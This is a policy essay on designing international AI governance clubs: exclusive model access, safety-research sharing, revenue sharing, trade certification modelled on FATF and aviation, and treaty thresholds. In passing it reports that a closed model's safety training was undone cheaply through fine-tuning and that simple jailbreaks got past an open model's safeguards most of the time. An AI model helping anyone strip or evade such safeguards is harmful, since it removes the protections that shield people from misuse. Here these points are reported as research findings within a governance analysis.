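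The interruption lasted only weeks, but a state that had given up its own AI programme in return for such access would have had no alternative. A club could reduce this risk by having providers in several member states, so that no single government could cut off all access.

### MAGIC: one laboratory for all members

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would make the club the only source of advanced models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes one highly secure laboratory with the sole right to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Members would require cloud companies to block training runs above that limit on their territory. They would also deny AI chips, chip designs and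 chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules.

The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations per training run, which members would lower as algorithms improved. This is strict, since the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities only above 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. MAGIC's own researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger ones only after proving those safe.

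Members would receive what the laboratory produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to be scientific discoveries first, perhaps including medical breakthroughs, and later a share of the wealth that general-purpose systems create. A discovery is a club good in the strict sense because sharing it with one more member costs almost nothing. Many states would take part in the ban on other advanced development, but few would have people inside the laboratory. Even researchers from member states would see only results that had passed a safety review.

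Members would give up their own projects at once but might wait years for the reward. If restraint costs a member 6 a year and the laboratory's results are worth 20 a year from the sixth year on, the member does not break even until the eighth year. Until the results arrived, only the threat of losing chips would keep members in the club. Withholding a cancer treatment from the citizens of non-members would also be hard to defend. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves cite the trade agreement that let poorer countries make medicines developed in richer ones as an encouraging precedent.

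The proposal does not address whether such a ban is politically feasible, but it outlines a way to begin. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development would each impose a national ban, and a treaty would follow. States could then join one at a time. But the laboratory would have a monopoly only once every state capable of advanced development had stopped. Until then, it would have to compete with models that other developers sell or give away.

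### How far behind the free models are

An outsider that cannot get a club's model can download an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model lags behind closed ones, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refuses to use Chinese models must accept a longer delay.

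Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026, Barry compared models' hacking abilities for the research group Epoch AI and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions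 they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what an outsider would be missing.

Members could be further ahead than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A club could give members those models before release. A member that got a model two months early would be two months ahead of outsiders who bought it on release, and about five months ahead of those who waited for a free equivalent.

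For now, though, outsiders can buy most of the best closed models too. Access becomes a member benefit only if developers refuse to sell to outsiders or make them wait. Someone would then have to compensate the developers for lost sales, or governments would have to make their own companies bear the loss.

Withholding a model may also slow down rivals that train on its outputs, but a case from 2026 suggests that the effect can be small. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without human help, and gave it only to chosen organisations. About four months later, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and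 colleagues (2026). In June Anthropic had expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

### What a lead of three or six months is worth

If outsiders can use a model that is three months old, a club's offer is worth only the difference between that model and the newest one. How large the difference is depends on how fast AI is becoming more useful. If the value of the best available AI multiplies by *g* each year, and members are *L* years ahead, the share of its value that outsiders miss is

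1 − *g*^(−*L*)

| Yearly growth in the value of the best AI | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Doubles | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| Quadruples | 29% | 50% | 75% |

In the free-riding example, joining left a state 5 worse off. Suppose that access to the best AI is worth 20 a year to that state, and that this value doubles annually. A three-month lead is then worth about 3.2, which is too little to make it join, while a six-month lead is worth about 5.9, which is just enough. Any payment the member makes for the service reduces these amounts.

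The twelve-month column applies to a state without a data centre. The largest free models need a lot of hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips take up to a year to match the frontier. Hosted access could therefore be worth three times as much to such a state as to one that can run Kimi itself, unless an outside company will run the large free models for it at a low price.

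These are averages, and the value of a lead varies greatly by task. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, notes that many people still pay for the most capable model, but costs fall dramatically once a freely licensed model can do a given job. A ministry that mostly translates documents would gain almost nothing from being three months ahead. A power company trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do could gain a great deal, and the benefit would outlast the lead because the flaws it fixed would stay fixed.

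A short lead also makes expulsion a weak punishment. An expelled member can fall back on the free models, so in the middle row of the table it loses 16% or 29% of the value, however much its economy depends on AI. If progress at the frontier stopped, as some proposed agreements intend, the free models would catch up within months and nearly all of that loss would disappear, unless the halt also covered new open-weight releases.

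### The dilemma of withholding safety research

AI safety research is another possible reward. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models under agreements with developers. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

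Developers might hesitate to give outside researchers access to their models, because the researchers could copy them or learn how to reproduce them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that many studies don't need full access. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary connection to the model. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but researchers can often use an older, less sensitive model for this. The project might also draw safety experts away from the companies that most need them, though joint appointments could partly prevent this.

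It is harder to decide who should get a result that is both commercially valuable and important for safety, such as a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Publishing the method gives members no advantage over outsiders, but if the project reserves it for members, outsiders' less reliable systems endanger members too.

Suppose that members together lose 10 a year in extra risk when a particular outsider lacks a safety technique, and would gain 40 a year if that state joined and restrained its developers. Suppose also that it will certainly stay out if the club publishes the technique. With a probability *p* that withholding brings the state in, withholding is better for the members only if

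40*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

so *p* must be above 20%. A single technique will rarely have that much influence on a government that would have to hold back its whole AI industry.

The threat to withhold the technique is also hard to believe. Once the state has refused to join, the members do better by giving it the technique, since each further year of withholding leaves them 10 worse off. If the state expects them to give in, it has no reason to join. A threat to withhold chips is easier to believe, since carrying it out doesn't make the members less safe.

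Publishing everything would do the most to protect people from outsiders' systems, but the club would then need another benefit to offer its members. Publishing can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

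A club could avoid most of the harm to outsiders' safety by withholding only the safety results that also make AI more capable. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that researchers who want models that are easier to control might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller one. The same method could make the largest models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore review results before sharing them even with members, whereas the Safety Project would license valuable inventions to members as a reward. The licences would attract more states, but they would also speed up the members' own AI development. A club would also need independent reviewers, because it could make its offer more attractive by classifying safety results as capability results.

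Sharing results early with members and publishing them later is a compromise. In the example, members lose 2.5 from a three-month delay, compared with 10 for each year of withholding. Outsiders have less reason to join if they know they'll get each result free in three months. Early sharing may still suit findings that lose most of their value quickly, such as warnings about newly discovered flaws. It also makes sense for safety when the members are the ones who can fix the problem.

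### Project Glasswing: early access with conditions

Anthropic tried a version of early sharing when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

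The partners were to use the model for defensive work and, as far as they could, share information and good practice with one another. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that users initially signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing findings.

This left other organisations exposed to flaws that the partners already knew about. Jacob Warner, an IT director quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026), said that hoarding the findings had created "an untenable security imbalance". In May Anthropic changed the terms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners could now pass findings to other security teams, regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers and the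 press, as long as they followed the usual norms for responsible disclosure. Access to the model stayed exclusive while the safety findings became much more widely available, which is close to the division that the Safety Project would make.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing them. A head start is worth less to members that can't act on what they learn before it ends.

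The programme began with invitations, but since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This move towards admitting applicants who meet stated conditions is encouraging for a club that hopes to grow in the same way. But the conditions concerned how partners handled the model and its findings. Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves, did not have to slow that work to take part. Organisations will evidently accept rules on security and use in return for a few months' lead, but a promise to restrain their own AI development would be a much greater sacrifice.

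### Sharing AI revenue

Money avoids several of these problems, because a club can pay members without paying outsiders, and the payments don't spread dangerous technology. Justen suggests that governments could receive either fixed sums or a percentage of the profits of an index of AI companies.

A share of companies' profits has an advantage over a fixed payment when restraint requires a state to give up more each year. If a state gives up advantages worth 6 in the first year by joining, and that amount doubles every year, a fixed payment of 7 is enough only for the first year. A share of profits that pays 7 in the first year and also doubles will pay 14 in the second, when the state gives up 12. The share would fall short if profits grew more slowly than the advantages a state gives up, for instance because the main advantages were military.

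Most of the gains from AI may go to companies, as Justen notes, which would leave the American government with little more than higher tax revenue to share. A promise to pay foreign governments from that revenue would depend on future legislatures. It might also encourage some states to speed up their AI programmes so that they could demand more for slowing down. A club could discourage this by basing payments on population or income instead of the size of the programme a state gives up, but a leading AI state would then have little reason to accept.

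A member that leaves keeps what it has already received, so the club should provide benefits in stages. Justen mentions a speculative arrangement in which members also deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it if they break the rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution with technology transfer, training and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Such a package suits states that want the benefits of AI but have no frontier developer to restrain.

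### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Money and monitored access may not be enough for states that have frontier developers. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient largely unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Monitored use of a model counts as benefit-sharing, while power-sharing includes giving a state a copy of the weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the leading project develops and uses its models. The line is blurred because a very large and irrevocable payment can also shift the balance.

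The difference matters most for China. If China stopped its most advanced AI development in return for revenue and access to American models, it would fall behind while the American project continued. If the United States later broke its promise, China would have neither the benefits nor the ability to compete. Justen concludes that only a credible share of power might secure such an agreement.

Countries usually make promises credible through methods such as treaties, inspections and small reversible steps. For example, China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. But these methods may fail as one side approaches overwhelming superiority, because it could then break its promises with few consequences. The agreement would have to transfer some real control before that point, while the weaker side could still refuse.

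Sharing power also has drawbacks. A state given a copy of the weights could race from a better starting position, and no one could take the copy back. A vote on major decisions is safer, but becomes impractical as the club grows. If every member could veto each new model, the club would again need everyone's consent, this time for every decision. A workable club might therefore give joint control to the few indispensable states and offer the rest benefits and lesser roles, such as adding their own tests to those that new models must pass. States with lesser roles may resent this, though they would still have more influence than they do now.

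### The case for giving models away

Some people object to using models as a reward. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is close to a pure public good. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that such models are among the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips used for AI. A government elsewhere can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and laws without sending its citizens' data abroad.

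The same paper warns that restrictions may push users towards unsupervised services instead of making them safer. It also disputes that closed models are secure. In one experiment it cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models for less than $0.20.

The main reply is that a developer can't recall released weights to correct a mistake, a point Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) emphasise in *Beyond the Binary*. A company can repair a weakness in a hosted model for every user, or close the account of someone who misuses the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against the protected Claude models. Their employer sells Claude, but the difference is large.

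Every strong model that a developer gives away also reduces what a club can offer its members. Members might therefore agree not to publish the weights of their best models. The rule would promote safety, but it would also protect the value of membership, and outsiders could reasonably suspect that this was its real purpose. It would not bind developers in non-member states, and China's open models already give other countries an alternative to joining.

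Members could publish models that are no better than the best free ones. The club would lose almost nothing, because outsiders already have the equivalent, and countries that distrust Chinese models would have another choice. Özcan and colleagues would also require evidence that developers can manage the risks of each release. This is a sensible further condition, since even an older model can be dangerous.

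Even when models are free, a club could still offer its members other useful benefits, such as the computing power to run them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity so quickly that it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Moonshot still planned to release the weights, partly so that others could run the model on their own machines. But a state without such machines gains little from a free copy of a very large model.

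## Offering trade and market access to members

Free models weaken a club's offer of AI access but not its offer of market access, because a state that can download a good model still needs somewhere to sell what it produces. The plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on this need. States that regulate AI adequately would trade freely in AI products with one another and refuse to buy them from other states.

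### Certifying states instead of companies

The plan would first create a new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), to set minimum standards for regulating frontier AI and certify the states that meet them. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a state would have to license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The IAIO would check whether a state had passed these laws and whether its regulators could enforce them.

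Certified states would then change their trade laws to ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also ban exports of AI chips and models to those states.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot punish anyone, so enforcement falls to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

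The import ban would likewise cover all of an uncertified state's AI products, including safe ones, so it would put pressure on dangerous projects inside that state that a ban on only unsafe products would miss.

National regulators would inspect companies, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. Trager and colleagues chose this division because international inspectors inside the leading laboratories might pass technical secrets to rivals. The division doesn't entirely remove the need to share sensitive information. To set a sensible limit on computing power, for example, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods had become, and companies may not want to disclose that.

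The plan covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its armed forces built AI more dangerous than any company's. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military agreements would take longer.

### What an exporter would lose by staying out

Suppose that a mid-sized economy exports $100 billion of goods and services a year, and that half of them involve AI somewhere in the supply chain. A bloc of certified states buys a share *b* of these exports. If the bloc shuts out the half that involves AI, the exporters find other buyers for most of it but lose 20% of its value. The yearly loss, in billions of dollars, is

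100 × *b* × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10*b*

If the AI rules cost the economy $3 billion a year and joining had no other cost, the country would gain by joining once the bloc bought more than 30% of its exports.

Trager and colleagues also suggest a stronger version, in which the IAIO would certify a state only if that state barred AI products from uncertified ones. This enforcement clause gives the exporter a second cost, because it must give up some of its own suppliers. Suppose that this cost is 4(1 − *b*), so that it is highest when most of the world is still outside the bloc. The gain from joining is then

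10*b* − 3 − 4(1 − *b*) = 14*b* − 7

and joining pays only if the bloc buys more than half of the exports.

| Share of exports the bloc buys | Loss from staying out ($ billion) | Gain from joining, no enforcement clause | Gain from joining, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −2 | −5.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |

Countries differ in how much of their exports they sell to the bloc. A neighbour that sells 60% of its exports to the founders would join at once. Its trading partners would then be selling a larger share of their exports to members, giving them more reason to join. Membership could spread this way one state at a time, as long as the founders' markets were large enough to attract the first few.

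Some states would never join just to protect their exports. In the example, a state can lose at most $10 billion by staying out, so one that would have to give up $15 billion a year from a leading AI industry does better outside a bloc of any size. The United States and China are the most likely to be in that position, and both also have huge domestic markets. Market access is better suited to recruiting the many states that could host frontier developers later.

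The result also depends on how much of a country's trade involves AI. If the share were a tenth instead of half, the loss would be at most $2 billion, and even this exporter would stay out. The threat should therefore grow stronger as AI spreads through the economy.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually invites free-riding, because each of the other states loses trade by punishing it and would rather leave that to the rest. Trager and colleagues argue that the enforcement clause partly reverses this problem. Every member's law would already bar goods from uncertified states, so enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

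In a hypothetical bloc of ten members, one breaks the rules and loses its certificate. Trade with the rule-breaker is worth 4 to each of the other nine, and trade with any other member is worth 2. Without the clause, each of the nine does better by continuing to trade with the rule-breaker. With the clause, a member that does so keeps the 4 but loses its own certificate, and so loses 2 for each of the other eight that enforces the rules. A member is better off enforcing them if at least three of those eight do the same, and 12 better off if all eight do.

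The clause therefore removes a member's reason to free-ride only if that member expects the others to enforce the rules. If all members expect the rules to lapse, the rules will lapse. Automatic trade laws help because they give each member good reason to think the others will enforce the rules at first.

The clause fails if the rule-breaker's market is large enough. If trade with the rule-breaker were worth 20 to each of the others, a member that refused to enforce would keep the 20 and lose at most 16. Trager and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade, after which the agreement might shrink to its weaker version or collapse. Their claim holds for small and medium-sized members, but not for the few whose markets everyone else needs.

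The scheme also depends on the IAIO's willingness to withdraw certificates. Governments would sit on its board, and each might prefer to leave voting against an ally to others. A member could also keep the required law but tell its customs officers to enforce it loosely. Trager and colleagues reply that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The clause makes members more likely to stay but discourages early joining. When the bloc buys between 30% and 50% of the exporter's goods, the clause would make the exporter refuse to join when it otherwise would. A club could start without the clause and announce a date for it to take effect, as long as the bloc could expect to be large enough by then.

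### The money-laundering blacklist

The best evidence on how such pressure works comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering and which now also sets standards against terrorist financing. It has only about 40 members, but FATF (2026) describes a global network of more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards. The FATF therefore spread its rules well beyond the states that wrote them, without waiting for every country to consent.

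Assessors rate each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with too many failing ratings gets time to improve, and if it makes too little progress, the FATF names it publicly. Most countries named this way go on the "grey list", which is for those that have agreed to a plan to fix the problems. The "blacklist" is for the most serious cases. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, noted that the FATF had called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

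A country leaves the grey list after inspectors visit and confirm its reforms. Bulgaria, for example, agreed to a reform plan in October 2023. In its June 2026 grey list statement, the FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit. Bulgaria came off the list that October, along with three other countries (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

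The FATF cannot impose sanctions itself. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks enforced its standards by moving resources away from listed states. This made it more expensive not to comply, and significantly more states passed laws against financing terrorism as a result. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009, the year before the present lists began, and more than 100 had them about six years later. Banks in listed countries often lobbied their governments for stricter rules to get the country off the list, as did companies in the Philippines that handle money sent home by workers abroad.

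Other researchers doubt that the lists do much financial damage. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran Morse's analysis of cross-border bank liabilities and found that gaps in the data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to 10. The effect disappeared when they included all 47, though they had to leave out the control variables to do this. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. But *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared countries on an earlier blacklist with statistical estimates of how they would have fared without it, and found that listing significantly reduced income per person in some of them.

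The evidence that the laws spread is much stronger than the evidence for the financial penalty that is supposed to explain it. Governments may have acted because they expected to lose money, whether or not they would have. The same fear could help an AI blacklist work, but perhaps only if compliance would require little of governments. A government has little reason to question the threat if it only has to pass a criminal law, but it would check carefully whether listed countries really suffer before restraining a valuable AI industry.

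Passing a law is also easier than making it work. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they caution that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

### Whether AI companies would react as banks do

Banks avoid risky customers because regulators fine banks that accept them. Morse told a UCLA Burkle Center audience that such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and that Standard Chartered had been fined $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank cannot investigate every customer thoroughly, so a list of risky countries is a convenient shortcut.

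The nearest counterparts in AI are cloud providers and chip sellers. They are few and large, and export controls already require them to check who their customers are. If they faced heavy fines for supplying dangerous developers, they would probably avoid customers in uncertified states even where the law allowed the sale. The licences and liability rules that Trager and colleagues propose could create this pressure. Without such penalties, companies would have little reason to act on a list of poorly regulated states.

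Even then, outsiders could avoid the pressure in ways that banks cannot. An international bank transfer needs a willing bank at the other end, but a developer can download an open-weight model without a supplier's help. A country with its own chips and data centres could also do without foreign cloud providers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on AI rules, but it assesses products instead of countries. Its AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A foreign company that meets the requirements can sell in the EU whether or not its own government regulates AI.

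The Act therefore puts direct pressure on companies and only indirect pressure on governments. Indirect pressure can still be strong, and Trager and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. But a government gives up little by requiring at home what its exporters already do for European customers. Stopping a frontier training run would be a much larger sacrifice, and the Act gives a government little reason to make it if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model in Europe.

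In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed some of its most demanding requirements, those for "high-risk" systems. The general starting date did not change (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date for two new bans.

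| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General application | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The stand-alone systems include those for hiring, education, credit checks, policing and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The rules for these systems will start 16 months later than planned.

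Delays like this weaken a threat to close a market. If the exporter in the example saw only an even chance that the bloc would impose its import ban, its expected loss from staying out would halve to 5*b*. Even without the enforcement clause, it would then join only if the bloc bought more than 60% of its exports.

### Tracing AI inside goods and services

Trager and colleagues propose that importing states require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified state. Customs officers can't tell which model helped to design a washing machine as easily as they can spot a shipment of chips. Taken literally, the rule covers a supplier's supplier that wrote some of its software with a model trained outside the bloc, as well as a company inside the bloc that downloads such a model. If China stayed out, companies in certified states could no longer use Kimi K3.1 Pro,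 the best open-weight model, in anything they sold to one another.

The forestry industry tries to solve a similar problem by auditing every company that handles certified wood between the forest and the shop. Auditing works less well when the supply chain is long. Suppose a product has 200 suppliers, and each one's statement about the AI it used has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all 200 statements are correct is about 13%.

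Certifying states makes an importer's task easier, because the importer needs to know only where a model was trained, not how safely. Trager and colleagues also mention methods for marking digital files so that later users can check their origin. But a supplier could still fail to disclose a model it had used, and the finished product might show no trace of it.

A club could limit the ban to products that contain or provide AI, such as a self-driving car or a hosted chatbot. An importer might then have three suppliers to check, and the chance that all their statements were correct would rise to 97%. But less of each outsider's trade would be at risk, so the club would have to be larger or ask for less.

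### Trade law and the security exceptions

An import ban based on a product's origin would conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO) rule against treating trading partners differently, so a club would have to rely on the WTO's exceptions. Trager and colleagues argue that two of these should cover the plan, though they note that lawyers still debate how far trade law applies to AI.

One exception to WTO rules allows measures necessary to protect life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide what is necessary, WTO panels consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that controls based on internationally agreed standards would probably qualify if they reduced the risks from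 AI.

A country that challenged the ban would probably focus on alternatives to it, such as testing each product, as the EU does. The club could answer that product tests can't detect a dangerous project elsewhere in the same country. That is a good reason to exclude products from a state with a frontier developer, but it doesn't justify excluding a furniture maker's products very well when the only problem is that a supplier used an uncertified chatbot.

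The other exception lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". This wording leaves much to the state's judgement. However, the clause that Trager and colleagues cite applies in time of war or another emergency in international relations, and a club would find it hard to present a permanent import policy as a response to either. Export bans on advanced chips are more obviously connected to security, because armed forces use chips too.

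Trade law also favours technical rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply. These standards would be easier to defend if many states had helped to write them, so the founders have a reason to consult widely even if few states adopt the rules at first. AI import bans would have a stronger legal basis than Nordhaus's uniform tariff because they restrict only goods connected to the danger.

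### States that cannot afford certification

A poor country may want to comply but be unable to pay for it. Suppose access to the bloc is worth $100 million a year to a small exporting country, but running a competent AI regulator would cost $150 million. The country would stay out, and the bloc would penalize it even though it could not afford to comply.

Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO offer to monitor companies on behalf of states that asked. If the service cost the small exporter $30 million a year, joining would leave it $70 million better off. The risk of leaking secrets would be low, since few of these states have a frontier developer. Each government would still have to punish companies that broke the rules.

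Aviation is an encouraging precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, the civil aviation agency's staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped the country fix its safety problems.

The FATF's record is less reassuring. Haiti has been working through its action plan since June 2021. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF recognised the government's efforts in a very difficult security situation, but noted that every deadline had passed and kept the country on the list. It also told governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home, and said its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Yet Morse reports that banks sometimes cut off listed countries because the little business they do there isn't worth the risk. An AI club could find it just as hard to control how companies use its list.

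The club could keep its market open to a poor state while that state carried out an agreed plan, and exclude only governments that refused to try. This grace period would need limits on large data centres. Otherwise, a developer could move to a country with provisional access and train its models there before anyone could supervise it.

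## Admitting members: founders, thresholds and entry terms

Besides setting any grace period for poor countries, a club's founders must decide who writes the first rules, how many states must join before the rules take effect, what terms later applicants must accept, and whether existing members can block their entry.

### Who writes the first rules

A few like-minded governments can agree faster than 190, but they tend to write rules that suit themselves. Suppose each member adds one unit of safety for every unit the rules cost it. Five founders would each accept rules costing 8 units a year, while five other states would accept no more than 5. If the founders apply their preferred rules to every member, the others stay out and the club adds 40 units of safety (5 × 8). If the rules cost 5, all ten join and the club adds 50 (10 × 5). If the founders keep the strict rules for themselves and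 let the others join on easier ones, the club adds 65 (40 + 25), but the founders' companies would then complain that their competitors face lighter rules.

Founders can easily misjudge what other states will accept if those states don't help draft the terms. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

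### How many must join before the rules bind

Almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, so they bind nobody until a set number of states have ratified (formally consented to) them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). The paper adds that little is known about how well these clauses promote cooperation.

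In the earlier free-riding example with ten states, each state that exercised restraint gave up 6 and provided a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself, so none joined. Now suppose that the treaty takes effect only with seven members and lapses if membership falls below seven. The first six signatories risk nothing, because they have no obligations until a seventh signs. The seventh state's signature brings about restraint by all seven, so it gets 7 − 6 = 1 by signing and nothing by refusing, and it signs.

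Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why states that expect to be tempted to free-ride would commit to a minimum participation threshold. They modelled treaty-making as a three-stage game that determines both the threshold and the number of signatories. In equilibrium, some of the states form a coalition, and the threshold keeps it stable.

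A higher threshold gives each member more but is harder to reach. The last column assumes that each of the ten states is 90% likely to ratify, whatever the others do.

| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 99% |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 93% |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 74% |
| 10 | 4 | No outsiders | 35% |

(The payoffs are for a treaty with exactly the required number of members.) The 90% figure is probably too high for the lower thresholds, where outsiders do so much better than members that each state will hope others sign instead. It may be too low for a threshold of ten, since nobody can then free-ride. But requiring every state to join brings back the unanimity problem, because one state with a domestic quarrel can stop the treaty, and any state can demand concessions in return for its signature. If 190 states were each 99%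 likely to ratify, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 15%.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with students supports the same conclusion. Groups of five succeeded far more often when four players were enough than when all five were needed.

A threshold protects early joiners, but it may give nobody a strong reason to join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the emissions of industrialised countries, became binding only after enough countries had ratified it. Barrett found that this threshold did little to change their behaviour. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb, which weakened the treaty. The threshold probably helped them get this credit, because each large emitter that stayed out made the remaining ones harder to replace.

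Founders can also design the threshold to give more weight to the states that matter most. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the treaty text, which required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites an estimate that American industry used a third of all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important group of these chemicals. The European Community used almost as much. The treaty could therefore hardly have started without either of them, but no small country could block it.

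### What latecomers accept and who can keep them out

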